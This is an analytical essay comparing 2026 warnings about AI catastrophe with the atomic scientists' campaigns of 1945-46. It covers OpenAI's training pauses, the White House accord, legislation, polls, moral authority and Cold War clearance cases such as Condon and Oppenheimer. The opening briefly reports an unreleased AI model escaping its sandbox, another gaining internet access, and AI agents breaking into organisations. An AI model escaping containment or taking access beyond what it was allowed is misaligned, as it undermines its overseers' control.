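OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in 2026, each time after an incident with its own systems, although the pauses resembled what the campaigners had asked for. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the first pause came in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September another model briefly gained limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October with tighter security and no internet access for frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. That day two outside groups of safety evaluators said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems.

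A company whose software breaks into other systems has reason to stop and fix it, even if nobody has warned of extinction. The warnings may have made OpenAI more willing to stop training altogether, but the incidents explain the timing much better.

The White House at first dismissed the warnings. In mid-September President Donald Trump said that all the United States needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). That month he told a conference by telephone that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "hoax". Yet by the end of September he had signed an accord with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord was voluntary, although the White House was considering whether to give it legal force (Open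 Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, 2026).

By early December, each of the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each would also "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

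The accord is probably the best evidence so far that the warnings had influence. Trump changed course within about two weeks of the executives' public appeals, and the companies promised to do some things for the government that not all of them had been doing before. But he gave up little by agreeing to a voluntary accord, and it may have helped both him and the companies put off a binding law. It is also hard to separate the researchers' influence from their employers'. Amodei and Altman could reach the president directly, and we do not know how far their own staff had persuaded them.

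Trump has not agreed to slow AI development. In November, after his party lost the midterm elections, he said "I don't mind guardrails" but rejected any that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. About ten days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

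### Legislation and the talks with China

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states acting without one. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the vote and the order. It also reports that Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after an industry group had asked him to veto it.

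The same group counted 131 state AI laws passed in 2025. That figure covers every kind of AI law, and the group opposes separate state rules, so the count is weak evidence that legislators were responding to warnings of catastrophe.

Utah is a more direct test because a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, wrote a bill about frontier AI. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. A House committee passed it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader, and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia has since unseated a state senator and plans to reintroduce the bill.

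The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new cross-party caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen House members, who want to investigate AI failures quickly and help write laws. One of the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the largest models, is rewriting it to add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Wang warned of the same danger, but the sponsor published an outline of her revisions three days before his essay, so his warning did not prompt them. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded to Wang directly, sharing his essay and calling for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

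The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks aimed to share ways of testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, as summarised by Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the Shenzhen summit, he announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the summit included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

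The table sorts these responses by the four levels of influence.

| Response | Position in early December 2026 | Highest level the warnings may have reached | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | Over, with new limits on internet access | Decision | Incidents with its own models |
| White House accord | Companies have deadlines in December and January | Decision, if the companies carry it out | The same incidents, and perhaps a wish to avoid a law |
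| Federal legislation | No comprehensive law, one major bill under revision | Agenda | Voters' worries about jobs and data centres |
| State legislation | Broad law in Connecticut, frontier AI bill defeated in Utah | Agenda in Utah, unclear in Connecticut | Consumer protection and child safety |
| US–China dialogue | Spoken agreement on human control of military decisions | Agenda | Each government's fear of accidents and of the other's weapons |

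Nothing in the table counts as a changed outcome. The catastrophe researchers fear has not happened, but it might not have happened by now even if everyone had ignored their warnings.

### What the public thinks

Americans are more uneasy about AI than Trump's position might suggest. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of US adults by the Associated Press and NORC. In the poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, Trump's main reason for not slowing down.

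According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Ansari's proposed ban on superintelligence may therefore have less support than the general alarm implies, though someone could support the ban and still want better medical software.

The polls of 1945 and 1946 are a reason for caution here, because most Americans then believed the atomic danger was real but did not treat it as urgent. The AP-NORC poll asked people to rate each priority separately, so they could call nearly everything important, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, worried mainly about self-driving trucks taking his job. He also thought of the film *Terminator*,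 but said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." People who had heard of the atomic bomb told interviewers much the same in 1946.

There is some evidence that AI now affects how people vote, which the bomb apparently did not in 1946. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. But the question combined the two subjects, so a voter angry about a data centre near her home would have given the same answer as one who feared extinction. The AP-NORC poll also found that few Americans thought either party better at handling AI, which makes it harder for worried voters to know whom to vote for.

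### What studies of the nuclear analogy conclude

Hatz searched for English-language research that draws on nuclear history to give advice about AI, and reviewed 43 works. Some cover the years before the first bomb, while others cover deterrence, international agreements or domestic safety regulation. Critics of such work object that AI has many civilian uses, that private companies develop it, that it is hard to detect, and that experts disagree about its risks.

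Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ a lot. Finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is a lesson, and remembering that officials once seriously discussed international ownership of uranium mines makes it easier to discuss ambitious plans now. This is true, but if both similarities and differences make the analogy useful, its usefulness doesn't show whether a particular lesson carries over. The number of studies she cites doesn't show this either, because she selected works that had set out to find lessons in nuclear history.

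Klyman and Piliero, who are more sceptical, think the differences matter more than the similarities and that policymakers should also learn from agreements on cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, observes that analysts have compared AI to at least fifty other things, but that the nuclear comparison has prevailed. Each difference weakens some of the lessons from the atomic scientists but not others.

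### Private companies instead of a state project

The scientists of 1946 wanted to change who ran a programme that the government already owned, which Congress could do with one law. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. A law comparable to the Atomic Energy Act would therefore have to bring private research under public control, which asks much more of Congress than moving laboratories from one government agency to another. AI researchers can still learn how to lobby from the campaign for civilian control, but it is a poor guide to what they should ask for.

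On the other hand, a company can change course without a law. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear attack, because each company head can decide to release a system that might eventually harm millions of people. The comparison is loose, since the harm would come later and through the people who use the system. But it suggests that a warning might work by persuading a few executives. The Chicago scientists had nobody like that to persuade, since Compton, who directed their laboratory, could not have stopped the bomb.

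Executives also have competitors. In a model by Stafford and colleagues that Hatz describes, races are particularly dangerous when the rivals are closely matched, and safety spending can add to the risk if it encourages companies to release less mature systems sooner. In 1946 the United States had an atomic monopoly to offer in exchange for an agreement, but no AI company has a comparable monopoly. A company that stops alone may therefore give up its lead without slowing the technology much.

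### A technology with many uses

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report could separate dangerous work from safe work because nobody could make an atomic explosive without uranium. Klyman and Piliero point out that an AI system that helps a chemist design a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. This difference seriously weakens the lesson that an international body could take over the dangerous part of a technology and leave the rest to everyone else.

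Computing power is the closest equivalent to uranium in AI. Training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised chips, and Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. The FRONTIER Act and the Utah bill both apply to developers who train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (individual calculations). But this threshold measures size, and a large model may be harmless while a smaller one is good at designing weapons. A limit on training also does nothing about models already released, since anyone can copy them and cheaply remove their safeguards.

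AI's wide use also changes the politics of restricting it. Very few people in 1946 would have missed the atomic bomb, but millions now use AI at work and would lose something in a pause, even if it prevented a disaster.

### A harm that has not happened

Everyone who heard the atomic scientists in the autumn of 1945 already knew about Hiroshima. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that nuclear governance was a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that AI had not yet caused mass deaths. AI agents have since broken into real organisations, but this is far less serious than the destruction of a city.

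AI researchers are therefore in some ways closer to Franck's group in June 1945, whose warning failed, than to the movement that lobbied Congress a few months later. This makes the movement's success in winning civilian control of atomic energy weaker evidence that warnings work before a disaster. The comparison with Franck's group is also imperfect, because it had to warn in secret, while AI researchers can warn in public.

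The atomic scientists also agreed on the mechanism. A chain reaction releases a known amount of energy, and any competent physicist could check the calculation. AI researchers describe several ways AI could cause catastrophe, from engineered diseases to a system that improves itself beyond human control, and they disagree about which are likely. Even on military uses, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war are still lacking.

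The lack of an agreed mechanism matters most for the lesson about forecasting. It makes a prediction that AI will escape control closer to the atomic scientists' prediction of nuclear war than to their accurate prediction about the Soviet bomb. An AI researcher's forecast of what the next model will be able to do is a better match for the Soviet bomb prediction.

### Software and inspection

Reactors are large, and other countries can detect a nuclear test. A trained AI model is a file, and copying it leaves little for a foreign inspector to find. This difference makes the test ban a weaker guide for AI, since scientists helped bring about that agreement by showing that governments could catch each other cheating. It also makes the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants' doubts about inspection more relevant.

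Secrecy would not solve the problem. Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, cites Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that the key ideas would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos. Rivals would stay close behind, so a laboratory that left its safety research until the last moment would have very little time to do it.

The lesson of the Baruch Plan is least affected by these differences, because it concerns what governments will accept. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues say that rivals will not consider a proposal fair if it makes one country's lead permanent. Trump says the United States is ahead and must stay there. China would have good reason to distrust an American proposal to freeze AI development at its present level, much as Stalin distrusted a plan that let the United States keep its bombs.

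Governments could share safety technology without settling who is ahead. Klyman and Piliero cite the American locks that prevented unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, which they say the United States shared with the Soviet Union. But Jeffrey Ding, whose research is also in Hatz's review, finds that sharing more complex safety technology takes a lot of trust, because each country risks exposing sensitive information. Explaining how to test an advanced model could reveal to a rival a good deal about how it works.

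Klyman and Piliero would rather limit what governments do with AI than what they build. Their examples include the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restrained how American and Soviet forces behaved near each other. The spoken agreement between Trump and Xi is a promise of this kind. A captain can see when a foreign ship comes too close, but neither government can easily tell whether an officer on the other side made a decision himself or simply approved a machine's recommendation.

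## Moral authority

Few people can check a technical warning, whether it is about a chain reaction or a superintelligent machine, so they also judge the person who gives it. Someone has moral authority when others listen because that person seems to speak from conscience rather than self-interest. This is different from expertise, since an expert may work for a company that profits from the advice. It is also different from fame, since famous people can have selfish motives. Einstein made a good chairman for a fund-raising committee in 1946 because he was far more famous than the people who had built the bomb.

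Moral authority depends on how a speaker appears to others, so it is not a reliable sign of sincerity. It is also not evidence of whether a warning is correct.

### Service, remorse and disinterest

The atomic scientists had built the weapon that many Americans believed had ended the war, so it was hard to dismiss them as pacifists. But their moral authority was fragile. Letters supporting their bill almost stopped after news of Soviet spying broke in February 1946. The scientists' expertise had not changed, so the drop may partly reflect lost trust, although the news also made people more afraid of the Soviet Union.

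Some of the scientists also showed remorse. In *Physics in the Contemporary World*, the text of a 1947 lecture, Oppenheimer (1948) said that "the physicists have known sin". He explained that physicists had suggested, supported and largely achieved the atomic bomb, using physics that came straight from their own laboratories and journals. *Time* magazine reported the remark under the heading "Expiation", so it reached many people outside physics.

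The lecture came too late to help pass the Atomic Energy Act. Oppenheimer had expressed similar feelings in the autumn of 1945, when he called the bomb "an evil thing", according to Nautilus, but his distress did not impress Truman. Oppenheimer was also supporting the War Department's bill that autumn, so the scientist best known for his remorse was on the opposing side in the movement's most successful campaign.

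Oppenheimer himself doubted that remorse gave scientists any special standing. In the same lecture he said that taking responsibility for the results of their work had been "very ineffective" and would remain so. At worst, he thought, scientists used this responsibility as cover for meddling in subjects they knew nothing about.

The scientists seemed to have little to gain from international control, which would have put the most powerful part of their field under foreign managers. However, the international authority proposed in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report would have offered physicists attractive research posts. The scientists had a more obvious interest in their other two demands, because they wanted to choose their own research and publish it.

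The scientists were open about wanting free research, and having a stake in the outcome didn't make their arguments wrong. But they won civilian control of atomic energy and public support for independent research, which served their profession, and lost on international control, from which they had less to gain. If their influence had come mainly from seeming disinterested, we would expect them to have done better on international control. The comparison is imperfect, because international control also needed Soviet consent.

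### Military money

Physicists benefited from the Cold War. The military supplied 96 per cent of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954, according to figures the historian Paul Forman published in 1987, as given in lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare. The figures probably count the civilian AEC as military, since Oppenheimer named it and the Office of Naval Research as the main funders of the new particle accelerators.

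The historian Daniel Kevles writes in *Cold war and hot physics* that defence agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science from 1945 to 1957, and that physics flourished under them. Galison writes in *Physics between War and Peace* that the war left university physicists with astonishing amounts of surplus equipment. Oppenheimer said in 1947 that physics was "booming", but he thought government enthusiasm was only a small part of the reason. He traced much of the new knowledge to ideas physicists had been working on almost a decade earlier.

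Most of this money came too late to affect how people judged the scientists in 1945, but it made their later advice harder to interpret. A physicist who recommended a new weapon in 1950 might have been protecting his laboratory's budget. There was more reason to take seriously a physicist who opposed it, because he was arguing against the institutions that paid for his research. The public couldn't see the budgets or most of the advice.

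### Rotblat, Meitner and Sakharov

Joseph Rotblat looks like the purest example of moral authority. He was the only wartime Los Alamos scientist to leave the project for moral reasons, according to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*. He first explained his decision publicly in the *Bulletin* article *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reprints part of it as *Rotblat Account*.

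Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. At a dinner in March 1944, he recalled, Groves said that the real purpose of the American bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked but kept working. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its project, and asked to go home to Britain. Security officers produced a thick file accusing him of spying. He refuted it, but they still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. He and James Chadwick, the head of the British team, agreed to say that Rotblat was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

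Rotblat also described why others stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work.

Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown gives a more complicated account, which Wellerstein (2012) summarises in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*. Brown argues that Chadwick pushed Rotblat out. Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists who wanted to visit a Communist physicist in Paris, and Chadwick could simplify matters by removing everyone who was not British from his team. That included Rotblat, who had refused to give up his Polish nationality. After the war, Rotblat spent some years teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would work on the British atomic programme. His own article warned that it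 left out personal matters that were not unimportant.

The timing of Rotblat's disclosure matters more here than his exact motives for resigning. His story does not seem to have been on the public record before 1985, so it gave him no standing with the public for four decades. By then he had helped to found Pugwash and had worked for it for nearly thirty years. Whatever Pugwash achieved in that time owed little to public admiration for his resignation. He and Pugwash received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, when the story was well known.

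Lise Meitner, a physicist whose discoveries had helped make the bomb possible, had narrowly escaped the Nazis, but she refused the Allies' invitation to join the bomb project. Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI* quotes her reply: "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" She had nothing to repent, and nobody could accuse her of wanting to protect a weapons budget. But the project went ahead without her, and she had no part in the arguments inside it.

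Sakharov's situation was the opposite of Meitner's. He pressed for fewer tests while building hydrogen bombs, which was awkward for a moralist, yet his weapons work let him advise Khrushchev in person. Khrushchev rejected the advice, but Meitner never had a comparable chance to give any.

### Warning and staying

Several AI researchers are now in a position closer to Sakharov's than to Rotblat's. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI do what its developers intend, agreed with Coxon's warning and kept his job. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Replies like Hubinger's shocked the writer Cal Newport more than the resignation did, and he titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

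The usual defence of staying is that leaving would make things worse. Coxon himself said that researchers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory.

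That belief might be correct, but people at every laboratory can hold it, and an outsider can't tell whether a researcher stays to reduce the danger or because he likes the work. Rotblat's experience is a reason for doubt, because many of his colleagues had joined mainly to beat Germany to the bomb and stayed after that purpose had gone.

Chief executives have the weakest claim to moral authority because they have the most power to stop development. Altman and Amodei both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Gardels reports in *An 'Oppenheimer Moment' For The Progenitors Of AI* that Altman has also wondered whether he did "something really bad" by releasing ChatGPT. Unlike Oppenheimer, who expressed remorse for a bomb he had already built, Altman went on to release more powerful systems.

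### Shares and the charge of hype

Many AI researchers own shares in the companies they warn about, and critics disagree about which way this biases them. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) argues that salaries, careers and stock options make researchers reluctant to admit that their products are dangerous, and compares these researchers to tobacco company representatives. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes the opposite charge, that talk of extinction attracts investors by making a company's technology sound powerful, gives executives more influence over regulation, and draws attention away from problems such as copyright and surveillance.

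If owning shares can motivate a researcher either to warn of a danger or to deny it, ownership is weak evidence about his honesty. The remedy he proposes is better evidence. A company may profit from a vague warning that its product could change the world, but it would probably lose money if the government made it stop training. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*), a request that is hard to explain as an attempt to raise share prices.

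Support for a coordinated slowdown doesn't fully answer the critics, because a slowdown could also protect the leading companies from new rivals. Rules that apply only to the largest models, such as those in the FRONTIER Act, are harder to explain as a favour to large companies, though those companies can most easily afford to comply.

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He claimed that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears in the press and express them in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If he is right, the companies' public statements understate how worried their leaders are. Outsiders cannot check what was said in private, although three Anthropic researchers publicly supported his general account.

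### Warnings that cost something

A warning is more convincing if the speaker loses by giving it. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have become his to keep. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, where he worked before, but a general slowdown, which his warning supports, would probably make them worth less.

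Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, and said that part of him regretted his life's work. He comes closest to Oppenheimer's mixture of achievement and remorse. He probably lost less in shares by leaving than Coxon did, since Axios presumes that researchers who left Google over safety had already received their shares.

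Giving up his shares does not explain why Coxon's warning spread, since his post already had more than 115 million views when Axios reported the sacrifice. Lichtenberg credits the timing more than the speaker, comparing the post with one that Jan Leike wrote on leaving OpenAI in 2024, which made much the same complaint and drew 6.1 million views. Views also measure only how many people noticed a warning, not whether they believed it.

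Researchers who stay can give shares away. Anthropic has offered to match employees' donations of up to a quarter of their equity grant, and OpenAI has also let staff donate shares, according to The Verge's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*. Donating shares removes the personal profit, but a donor who wants to help a charity as much as possible still has a reason to want the share price to rise. Another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. He may well mean it, but he gave up no equity by saying so.

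Academics can warn without owning any shares. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk, found that about 45 per cent of those whose employer it recorded worked at universities and only 4 per cent at frontier AI companies. But the careers of people who study a danger depend on others taking it seriously, and some of their funding comes from AI fortunes. The Next Web points out that if AI shares fell, the budget for AI safety work would shrink too, even if the work were needed more. Academic physicists in 1949 depended on the military in a similar way.

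### Whom the public trusts

Americans trust AI scientists less than other scientists. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* summarises surveys from 2023 to 2025 by the communication researcher Dror Walter and colleagues. On a five-point scale, AI scientists averaged 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with about 3.6 for both climate scientists and scientists in general. They also scored lower on freedom from bias, averaging 2.79 while the other groups averaged at least 3.24. Their scores were lowest on the question of unintended consequences.

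Respondents rated AI scientists in general, so we can't infer from the results how they would judge one who warns of catastrophe. Someone who distrusts the field might even find a dissenter more believable. Political ideology explained only 2 to 7 per cent of the variation in views of AI scientists, compared with 31 per cent for climate scientists, so people are less likely to reject a warning about AI because of their politics. But researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found partisan differences in whether people trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

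People who have little trust in AI scientists may trust others even less. In a 2025 poll by the Cicero Institute, 38 per cent named scientists and researchers as the people they most trusted to develop AI, and only 6 per cent named the government. The result comes second-hand from Echo Group, and the question was about developing AI, so the poll is only a rough guide to whose warnings people believe.

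Warnings given in person can change minds. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a discussion at Harvard of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20 per cent lowered it. The audience had chosen to come, and Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. The survey did not vary what listeners knew about the speakers' interests.

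No known experiment tests whether people believe an AI researcher less when they know he owns shares. Researchers could run one fairly easily by showing the same warning to randomly chosen groups and describing its author to some as a shareholder, to others as someone who gave up his shares, and to the rest as an academic who never had any.

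## Insider credibility and how governments withdraw it

A speaker has insider credibility when people believe his warning because he built the thing he warns about, or can see parts of it that they cannot. The atomic scientists had a great deal of it in the autumn of 1945. According to von Hippel, members of Congress and journalists were eager to meet them. Most of these scientists were young and unknown, so personal fame can hardly explain the interest. Their inside knowledge probably did more than anything else to get them a first hearing.

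Part of an insider's credibility is permanent, because a physicist who loses his security clearance still understands fission. But he no longer knows how many bombs the country has or what the newest design can do, so whoever controls access to that information can weaken a critic without answering his arguments. Access doesn't guarantee good judgment, since Groves had it and still wrongly forecast when the Soviets would build a bomb.

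### How the clearance system worked

The American government required every federal employee to pass a loyalty review to keep his job, and anyone who worked on secret projects also needed a security clearance (Wang, 2001, *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty*). A physicist in a government laboratory could need both.

Loyalty tests predate the atomic bomb. Wulf (1976), in *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission*, traces the modern ones to a 1939 law that barred from federal jobs anyone who belonged to an organisation advocating the overthrow of the government. In 1941 Congress gave the FBI $100,000 to look for such people. Investigators reviewed several thousand complaints, and the government dismissed 36 employees. A committee of officials called this result "utterly disproportionate to the resources expended". The low number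 could mean that few employees were disloyal or that the search was poor, and Congress continued to worry about Communists in sensitive agencies. In 1947 Truman ordered a loyalty programme for the whole government.

The FBI investigated the background of each person considered for access to restricted data, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) judged the results. The AEC's local security offices read the files and sent any that contained "substantially derogatory" information to a regional office. The commission did not issue official criteria for what counted as derogatory until November 1950, when they allowed its offices to judge cases more uniformly.

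Investigators collected a lot of information that had nothing to do with spying. David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, complained in his diary about what they reported as derogatory, such as a scientist's belief in collective bargaining or in the international control of atomic energy, or a donation ten years earlier to the defense of the Scottsboro boys. The Scottsboro boys were black teenagers whom Alabama courts had convicted of rape on very weak evidence. The US government had itself proposed international control to the United Nations in 1946, so a scientist could damage his clearance by agreeing with his own government's proposal.

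Robert Vought's case shows how the process worked for a little-known physicist without famous friends. The AEC gave him a hearing in 1948. By then he had accepted a job that needed no AEC clearance. Wang (2016), in *A State of Rumor*, notes that much of the discussion concerned a 1945 seminar series that was not in the charges against him. In February 1949 the commission's director of security wrote that employing him on secret work would not have endangered the country after all. Vought was lucky to get even this, because in later years the AEC would have refused a hearing to someone who had already taken another job.

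In April 1953, President Eisenhower issued an order replacing Truman's programme. A statement by a committee of the Federation of American Scientists, printed in Physics Today that July, explained that "security" had replaced "loyalty" as the test for federal employment, and that the head of each agency would make the final decision. The new test was less insulting to fail but much easier to fail, because someone who is completely loyal can still be a security risk if, for example, he talks carelessly or has relatives whom a foreign government could threaten.

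There is no reliable count of the scientists these checks harmed. The Nuclear Museum says, without giving a source, that by 1950 roughly 10 per cent of American scientists and engineers had to make loyalty pledges to keep their clearances, but signing a pledge is very different from facing an accusation. Kaiser finds in *“Atomic Secrets,” Physicists, and the Cold War* that theoretical physicists were the most frequent targets, with more than a dozen cases between 1948 and 1954, all connected to Oppenheimer. In 1953 the Army also suspended staff at its Signal Corps laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, and scientists at the time worried that the suspensions fell disproportionately on Jews. The government probably brought formal charges against only a small part of the profession.

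### The Condon affair

Edward Condon lasted only six weeks as Oppenheimer's deputy at Los Alamos, where he quarrelled with Groves over security and living conditions. After the war he became director of the National Bureau of Standards, advised McMahon's Senate committee and helped draft the Atomic Energy Act. This work made an enemy of J. Parnell Thomas, the congressman who had tried to stall the Act by alleging subversion at Oak Ridge. In 1947 Thomas became chairman of the House Committee on Un-American Activities (HUAC).

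On 1 March 1948 HUAC called Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Its evidence was thin, and it did not accuse him of any specific improper act. The committee pointed out that his AEC clearance was still pending, but the delay was due to a routine backlog. It objected to his contacts with foreigners and his membership of the American-Soviet Science Society, which was founded during the wartime alliance to exchange scientific information that was already public. It also quoted his March 1946 speech calling for scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union.

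HUAC's most serious allegation came from a confidential letter by J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI. Hoover wrote that Condon had been in contact with someone whom a confessed Soviet agent accused of espionage. HUAC left out the next sentence, which said there was no evidence that these contacts were related to spying. The Commerce Department, which ran Condon's bureau, apparently leaked the missing sentence to the press.

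Condon had powerful defenders. The Commerce Department announced that its loyalty board had already cleared him, a week before HUAC's report. The American Physical Society backed him within days, and the National Academy of Sciences in May. About 150 scientists, including nine Nobel laureates, endorsed a dinner in his honour. Truman refused to give Congress Condon's loyalty file, even after the House ordered him to release it. In September he appeared on stage with Condon and attacked smears against scientists as "un-American".

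Thomas himself went to prison for payroll fraud, but the reviews of Condon continued. The table follows Wang's account.

| Date | Who judged Condon | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 1948 | Commerce Department loyalty board | Cleared |
| March 1948 | HUAC | Named a weak link, without a hearing |
| Mid-1948 | AEC | Clearance granted, with "no question whatever" about his loyalty |
| 1951 | Commerce Department, under revised loyalty rules | Condon left government in August for a well-paid job at Corning Glass Works |
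| September 1952 | HUAC, after six hours of testimony | No evidence of wrongdoing |
| June 1954 | Navy, for a secret project at Corning | Cleared |
| October 1954 | Secretary of the Navy | Clearance revoked |

The Navy reversed course after the *Washington Post* reported that Condon had his clearance back. Vice President Richard Nixon, campaigning in Montana, publicly took credit for the reversal. Condon said at first that he would be glad to be cleared a fifth time, but in December he gave up and left Corning for university life. New York University offered him the chair of its physics department, then withdrew the offer amid rumours that it would lose federal money. In 1956 he found a post at Washington University in St. Louis, whose chancellor, Arthur Compton, had directed the Chicago laboratory during the war.

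Wang concludes that Condon kept his career and reputation but suffered greatly in other ways. Winning a review did not end the matter, because any agency could begin another. HUAC never proved anything against him, but it kept him defending himself for years and gained from the effort. In 1948 it asked for a record $200,000, double its previous budget, and the House approved the money by an overwhelming majority.

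### The Oppenheimer hearing

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission told Oppenheimer that it was suspending his clearance because of 24 allegations, according to Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security clearance review*. Most were about his friendships with Communists and his support for Communist causes before and during the war, but one was about his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. He could have resigned quietly as a consultant, but he asked for a hearing.

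The most damaging allegation against Oppenheimer involved his friend Haakon Chevalier, who had approached him during the war about passing information to the Soviet Union. TIME's *The Atom* reported in 1954 that Oppenheimer firmly refused but waited at least six months before telling Army intelligence about the attempt, and another four before naming Chevalier. In the meantime, he gave security officers a false story. In December 1953 he and his wife dined with Chevalier in Paris.

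The AEC ran the proceeding, which it called an inquiry, much like a trial but without a trial's protections. The three-member board, led by Gordon Gray, a university president, read the FBI's files before the hearing began. Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see the files because they had no clearance. The AEC's lawyer could therefore confront him about conversations from a decade earlier, using secret records he had no chance to check. The FBI had also been listening to his telephone calls, including calls with his lawyers.

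TIME's *The Oppenheimer Case* lists Gordon Dean, who had chaired the AEC from 1950 to 1953, among the witnesses who spoke for Oppenheimer. Edward Teller testified against him. *Oppenheimer security clearance hearing* quotes Teller, who believed Oppenheimer was loyal but wanted the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better". Judging by Oppenheimer's wisdom since 1945, Teller said, "one would be wiser not to grant clearance". Teller had strongly disagreed with Oppenheimer's advice in those years, and he treated what he saw as bad advice as a reason to deny him access to secrets.

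Gray's board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority said his conduct over the hydrogen bomb was disturbing enough to raise doubts about his future role. The AEC's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition in 1945, also recommended against restoring the clearance. Nichols added that Oppenheimer had been essential during the war but had become less valuable since, partly because other scientists had grown more skilled.

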